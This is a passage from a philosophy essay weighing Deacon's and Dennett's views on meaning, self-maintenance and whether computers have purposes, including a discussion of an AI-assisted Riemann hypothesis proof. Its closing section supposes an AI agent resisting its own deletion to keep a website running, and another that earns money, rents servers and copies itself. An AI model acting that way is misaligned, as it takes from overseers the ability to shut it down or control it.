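The coin machine shows the difficulty with this proposal. Slugs cause state Q just as quarters do. If Q is about whatever causes it, then it is about quarters-or-slugs, and nobody can fool the machine. Fodor spent years on this problem and proposed, roughly, that slugs cause the state only because quarters do, and not the other way round. That may work for some human concepts, but it doesn't seem to work for a device that responds to anything of the right size and weight. Deacon at least explains where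 the difference between correct and mistaken responses comes from.

### Bakker's blind spot

The fantasy novelist R. Scott Bakker, who writes about philosophy on his blog, *Three Pound Brain*, thinks Deacon is trying to explain something that isn't there. His essay *Incomplete Cognition* is an "eliminativist reading" of Deacon's book. Eliminativists hold that beliefs, purposes and meanings do not exist as we ordinarily describe them, so scientists should expect to replace these ideas instead of explaining them.

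*Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013), a reply to another of Bakker's posts, quotes his general argument that people have almost no access to the mechanisms of their own brains, so when they reflect on their thinking, they describe it in terms that leave out causes. Intentional relations, he argues, are only ways in which "our brain naturally mischaracterizes its own activity". On this view, the absence Deacon finds when he looks for the cause of a purpose reflects a limit on what people can observe about themselves, and it would be a mistake to look for the same absence in chemistry.

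This is a fair warning about relying on introspection, but Deacon's case for the autogen doesn't rely on it. A chemist could check whether the shell closes without introspecting at all. Bakker's use of "mischaracterise" is also a problem for him, because to mischaracterise something is to represent it wrongly, which requires both aboutness and a standard of correctness. He could call the word shorthand for some mechanical fact about brains, but he would then have to explain which mechanical fact makes one description of the brain wrong and his own right. That is close to the question Deacon was trying to answer.

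## Whether a mind needs a body that maintains itself

Deacon thinks that only things that can fare badly make mistakes of their own. If he is right, a computer makes none, because it does nothing to keep itself going. In his Oxford talk, Dennett drew a further argument from Deacon's book about how engineers build computers and whether they could add self-maintenance later.

### The postponed problems

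According to this argument, AI researchers have put off four hard problems: how a system could capture its own energy, repair itself, reproduce without help, and keep revising its own organisation in ways nobody planned. They hope to understand learning and self-guidance first. Someone writing a chess program, for example, plugs the computer into the wall and works only on the chess. Dennett thought this described the field accurately, but he called the postponement a gamble because the four problems may turn out to matter for understanding learning and self-guidance.

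Deacon thinks the gamble of leaving metabolism until later fails. He calls the resulting machines "parasitical", and New Savanna's *Has Dennett undercut his own position* (2015) quotes a fuller description of them as "artifacts that depend on a user for their energy", their upkeep and their interpretation. Dennett had already made a similar point against Kurzweil when he asked who would repair the robots once people were no longer necessary. Some people answer that superintelligent machines would keep us on as repairmen until the machines learned to do repairs themselves. According to Dennett, Deacon's reply is that engineers who postpone metabolism will end up with "the wrong architecture", so they can't simply add self-repair at the end.

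Deacon's book explains how computers and organisms differ in a passage that Potions for Muggles' *Organisms vs Machines* (2022) reproduces at length. A computer designer uses rigid parts and thresholds to stop heat and wear from affecting the result, because a stray fluctuation must not turn a 0 into a 1. Dennett illustrates the effort this takes with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was building a room-sized computer out of solenoids and switches as a hobby and told him that the hardest thing was making the parts enough alike. An organism consists of soft, irregular parts that keep breaking down, and it stays in order by constantly using energy to replace them. A repair robot attached to a computer would restore a pattern that an engineer had chosen, whereas an organism's repairs are part of the same chemistry that produces its pattern.

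This is a real difference in construction, but it does not yet show that there is anything a computer cannot do. Engineers insulate circuits from heat so that they can ignore it, which works for most purposes.

### Performing well and feeling something

Saying that a machine has the wrong architecture for a mind could mean that it will fail at problems people can solve. It could also mean that the machine feels nothing and means nothing by its output, however well it performs. One can accept either claim without the other, since a chess program can beat every grandmaster without caring whether it wins, and a mouse can be in pain even though it can't solve most of the problems people can.

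Deacon's plainest statement on whether a mind needs a self-maintaining body is about feeling. Logan quotes him as writing, on page 536 of his book, that computations and cybernetic processes "are insentient because they are not teleodynamic in their organization", meaning that their parts do not maintain one another and thereby the whole. On page 525, Deacon makes a claim about meaning when he writes that computation is "in the mind of the beholder". The switches change, and people interpret the changes as sums. Neither statement implies that the sums will be wrong.

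Deacon gave more of his reasons in the interview with The Jim Rutt Show. Every neuron works to keep its own metabolism going while other neurons disturb it, and he thinks feeling arises from this kind of work. Being startled, for example, feels like something because it interrupts what the nervous system was already doing and forces it to respond. A computer has no such activity of its own to interrupt.

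Deacon does not think self-maintenance is enough for everything we call feeling. Logan quotes him as saying the capacity to suffer needs a "higher-order teleodynamic loop", which brains make possible, so a bacterium can fare badly without suffering. He also does not reserve teleodynamics for living things, writing that it is "not necessarily limited to the biological". His argument therefore counts against minds in computers as we build them, but leaves room for another kind of artificial mind.

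Other writers with similar views do make a claim about performance. Jaeger (2023), a biologist whose argument also starts from the self-producing organism, argued that algorithms would not surpass humans in general intelligence and called true agency in artificial systems an "extremely unlikely prospect". Deacon comes close to such a claim in a sentence that Potions for Muggles quotes, which says that computations only transfer constraints imposed from outside, while cognition generates new ones. Read strictly, that suggests a computer could never come up with anything new. But Dennett was the one who put the argument mainly in terms of performance. He said that the parasitical architecture was "not going to do the work", and wondered whether "truly creative, open ended intelligence" might need parts that have to work to sustain themselves.

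### Neurons looking for work

Dennett found this idea attractive because it suggested what might be wrong with the usual picture of a computer. In ordinary software, no subroutine has to secure its own electricity or processor time. Dennett compared this to a planned economy in which the central committee provides for everyone, and called such designs "Politburo architectures", a term he borrowed from the computer scientist Eric Baum. He thought the brain was more like a free market, where no one is in charge and the members sometimes manage to cooperate.

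The members of this market are neurons. Their ancestors were single cells that survived on their own for over a billion years, and Dennett suggested that neurons had kept some of their resourcefulness. Neurons search for connections, and those that end up with no function die and the body reuses their parts. When neuroscientists told Dennett that dopamine was the brain's "currency of reward", he asked what the neurons bought with it, and his answer was time and influence.

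Dennett's main evidence was how readily brains reorganise themselves. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich mapped where a monkey's cortex responded to touch on each finger. He then surgically joined two of the fingers for a few weeks and mapped the cortex again. In Dennett's account, the two fingers now shared one smaller area, and neurons that used to serve them had taken on other functions. He explained this as "neurons looking for work", and said he knew of no computer hardware that came close to doing this.

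The experiment shows that the map changes, but not that neurons change it out of self-interest. Joined fingers touch things at the same time, so any learning rule that strengthens links between cells that are active together would tend to merge the fingers' areas on the map, whether or not the cells had anything to gain. Hungry neurons are one possible explanation of why brains have such a rule.

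Dennett's most speculative suggestion was that some neurons have gone feral. When farm pigs escape, their descendants resemble wild boars within a few generations, because breeding has switched off the genes for wild behaviour without removing them. Dennett proposed that something similar happened in human brains once they began to acquire memes, Dawkins's term for the words, tunes and habits that spread by copying. Memes compete for a place in the brain, and more selfish neurons might make the brain better suited to that competition. He warned that the idea might not amount to anything. If it is right, human cortical neurons should be more independent than those of apes, which have much less culture, but he cited no comparison of the two.

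Dennett adopted only part of Deacon's account, using metabolism to explain why the parts of a brain compete. Deacon also wants metabolism to explain why there is somebody for whom things go well or badly, and a crowd of selfish neurons doesn't form a self any more than a crowd of traders does. In the Rutt interview, Deacon says the network of neurons must also maintain itself, and that it is closely tied to keeping the whole body alive.

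### Competition as software

If competition is what matters, programmers can build it into software. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) states that software can in principle do anything hardware can, though often more slowly and with more energy. A programmer could give each simulated neuron an energy budget, increase the budget when the neuron was useful, and delete the neuron when the budget ran out.

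Dennett's functionalism made this hard for him to resist. In Oxford, he gave the stock market as one of his own examples, saying that programs were replacing shouting traders and that the market was a computational process either way. If a program can replace a trader's greed, it is hard to see why another could not replace a neuron's hunger.

Deacon has an answer, but it doesn't support the claim about performance. In Hunger for Wholeness' *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, he points out that a simulation of the solar system contains no gravity or mass. Similarly, when a simulated neuron "starves", the programmer's rule removes it from a table. Nothing physically falls apart, and the computer is in no more danger than before.

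Whether this matters depends on what the simulation is for. If its product is information, such as the answer to a sum, a chess move or a diagnosis, a good enough simulation is as useful as the original. But a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, and a simulated mind may likewise have nothing really at stake. Dennett would have denied this, but his denial would have relied on functionalism, the view that a mind is wholly a matter of what its states do, and Deacon disputes that view.

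### Dependence in living things

Being "parasitical" also counts less against a computer than it seems to. Many living things depend on others for energy, and Deacon himself calls the fertilised human egg "totally parasitic" in Hunger for Wholeness' *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*. Nobody concludes that an embryo has no purposes of its own in his sense. The difference must be that the embryo builds itself out of what its mother supplies, so the objection to a computer is that people make and repair it, not that it needs outside electricity.

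Logan makes even this less clear. He argues that language, culture, technology and science are teleodynamic, although they get all their energy from people, as some symbionts get theirs from a host. In his view, they maintain and reproduce themselves through us, and we benefit from them. Deacon's book also mentions social systems as possible examples. But if a language can qualify while getting all its energy from its speakers, one could argue that a widely used computer program can too. Deacon would do better to say that the community of speakers maintains itself, partly by means of its language.

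The literary scholar Hayles (2019), in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, starts from the same dependence but reaches the opposite conclusion to Deacon's. She accepts that computers are not autonomous, but thinks they evolve through their partnership with humans. She says that insisting only autonomous beings can be cognitive is "biologism", the mistake of applying biological reasoning to computers. Some of Deacon's later work supports her. He is writing a book about how living things become more complex by giving up abilities and relying on one another, and he hopes people and computers can combine their different strengths. That could make a computer part of a larger system that has purposes without giving the computer any purposes of its own, just as a kidney has a function in your body without wanting anything.

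New Savanna criticized a comparison Dennett liked to make between a word and a Java app that a child installs in its brain. Java runs on the kind of parasitical machine that Dennett now agreed was a poor model of the brain. I don't find this objection as damaging as it looks. A word does depend on a host for its energy and upkeep, so the comparison is apt in that respect. But Dennett could no longer describe the brain as an ordinary computer.

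### What they said later

Dennett kept the idea of competing neurons in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where a section heading includes the phrase "feral neurons" with a question mark. In *Meme Streak*, a review of the book, Kohn reported that Dennett now thought the mind "less like a computer than he had previously imagined". Dennett still treated the mind as an unusual kind of computer.

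In "What Can We Do?", an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Dennett himself described AI as parasitic on human intelligence because it extracts patterns from what people have written and made. He argued that we should build intelligent tools rather than artificial conscious agents, since we don't need such agents and have good reason not to want them. He didn't think they were impossible.

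Dennett attributed agency more freely in biology. In "Cognition all the way down" (2020), he and Levin urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. This extends the idea of the selfish neuron to the rest of the body. It also makes a living cell a better candidate for agency than the AI of the time. That is close to Deacon's ranking, but Dennett based his on what cells can do.

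In "The Problem with Counterfeit People", published in The Atlantic in May 2023, Dennett wanted the law to treat passing off a chatbot as a person much as it treats forging money. He warned that people can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly. He could call chatbots counterfeit and still be a functionalist, because the chatbots of 2023 copied only a person's conversation. A functionalist would count a perfect working copy of a person as a person, but these chatbots had no life to continue once the conversation ended, and nobody could hold them to a promise.

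Deacon's position changed less. In *Signs of Artificial Life*, a March 2023 talk, he proposed replacing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" with "I feel therefore I'm real". In the 2025 dialogue with Levin, he spoke of "normative chemistry", in which some outcomes are better or worse for the system itself. *Goals Go All the Way Down* reports that he also offered evidence from brain scans. When researchers record electrical signals and blood flow together, metabolic changes in some regions often come before any measurable electrical activity. Deacon takes this to mean that metabolism helps to interpret signals as well as supplying the power to send them. The timing is interesting, but it doesn't prove this, because metabolic changes could come first without playing any part in interpretation.

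Levin is more willing to attribute agency to machines. In a comment on the same page, he says that with enough effort an observer might find a minimal form of agency in sorting algorithms, the simple procedures that put a list in order. In Deacon's view, a sorting algorithm benefits only whoever wanted the list sorted.

By then Deacon often talked about language models, the systems behind chatbots. In September 2025 he compared people captivated by AI to Narcissus, who died gazing at his reflection, though he added that mirrors are useful if you know what they are. According to The Trajectory's *Terrence Deacon* (2026), a summary of an interview released in May, he calls these models a "deep fake" of intelligence because they produce convincing language without wanting anything, knowing anything, or caring what is true.

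### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Neither Dennett nor Deacon proposed a test to separate performance from meaning, but an event in November 2026 can serve as one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, an AI company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dating from 1859. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release ("Lean verification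 of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

This counts heavily against the claim that parasitical machines cannot perform well. Claude has no metabolism. It depends on power stations and technicians, and it runs on the sort of uniform chips that Dennett contrasted with the brain's hundred billion individualistic neurons. A defender of the claim could say that people chose the problem, and that continually finding new problems worth solving is harder. That may be true, but it is a much narrower claim than the one Dennett described in 2013, and it would be more convincing if its defenders named in advance something such a machine will never do.

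Dennett was still partly right about architecture. Claude's mathematical ability came from training, in which an automatic procedure makes a vast number of small adjustments to the connections in a network, rather than from code written line by line. That is closer to his bottom-up brains than to the top-down programs he criticised. Bottom-up organisation seems to have mattered a great deal for performance. But the units in the network don't have to work to stay alive, so that part of his account does not seem to have been necessary.

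The proof does not affect the claim about meaning. Deacon can point out that if the argument had contained a gap, the checking program would have rejected it, but Claude's computers would have run as before. His standard concerns how a system keeps itself in existence, so no theorem, however hard, could show that Claude meets it.

"Deep fake" is a poor description of a proof from a machine that feels nothing. It is still a proof, whereas a fake video of a politician is not a speech by that politician. The phrase suits conversation better, where we may care whether the speaker means what they say.

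Training is a bigger problem for Deacon than the theorem is. García-Valdecasas and Deacon test for benefit by asking whether a disposition's effects help keep it in existence. When engineers train a model by rewarding correct answers, the dispositions that produce correct answers last. Deacon can reply that the engineers' procedure preserves those dispositions, whereas an autogen's own chemistry rebuilds its shell. I think that is the right reply for him, but it means that persisting because of one's effects isn't enough, and that the system must also do the preserving itself.

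### An agent with someone else's goal

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online. The agent watches the traffic and, when a server fails, moves the site to another. For Dennett, the agent wants to keep the site up if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as wanting this. It doesn't matter that the company supplied the goal, since he thought natural selection gave us our own goals in much the same way. He could add that the agent wants this only in a very thin sense if it can't reconsider the goal or weigh it against others.

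For Deacon, the agent is an elaborate tool, and it is the company that wants the site online. The company would lose customers if the site went down, while nothing would be lost for the agent. Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, similarly distinguishes organisms, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, from current AI systems, which pursue "only externally assigned goals".

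The agent could still be dangerous. It can't keep the website up if someone deletes the agent, so it may act to prevent its own deletion. An engineer trying to switch it off would have the same difficulty whether Dennett or Deacon was right. Deacon would say that the agent protects itself in order to keep the website up, whereas a bacterium does everything else in order to stay alive.

That order could be reversed. An agent might earn money online, rent its own servers and copy itself, with only the copies that earn enough continuing to run. Hossaini thinks the more plausible danger from AI is agency of this biological kind, which need not involve great intelligence. Dennett would see a gradual change from the website agent and would ask how much more the new one could do. Deacon would have to decide whether it now maintains itself, since it pays for its own upkeep but people still make and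 repair its chips. If it also ran the chip factories, he would have little reason to call its goals borrowed, though by his account of suffering it might still feel nothing when it failed to achieve them.
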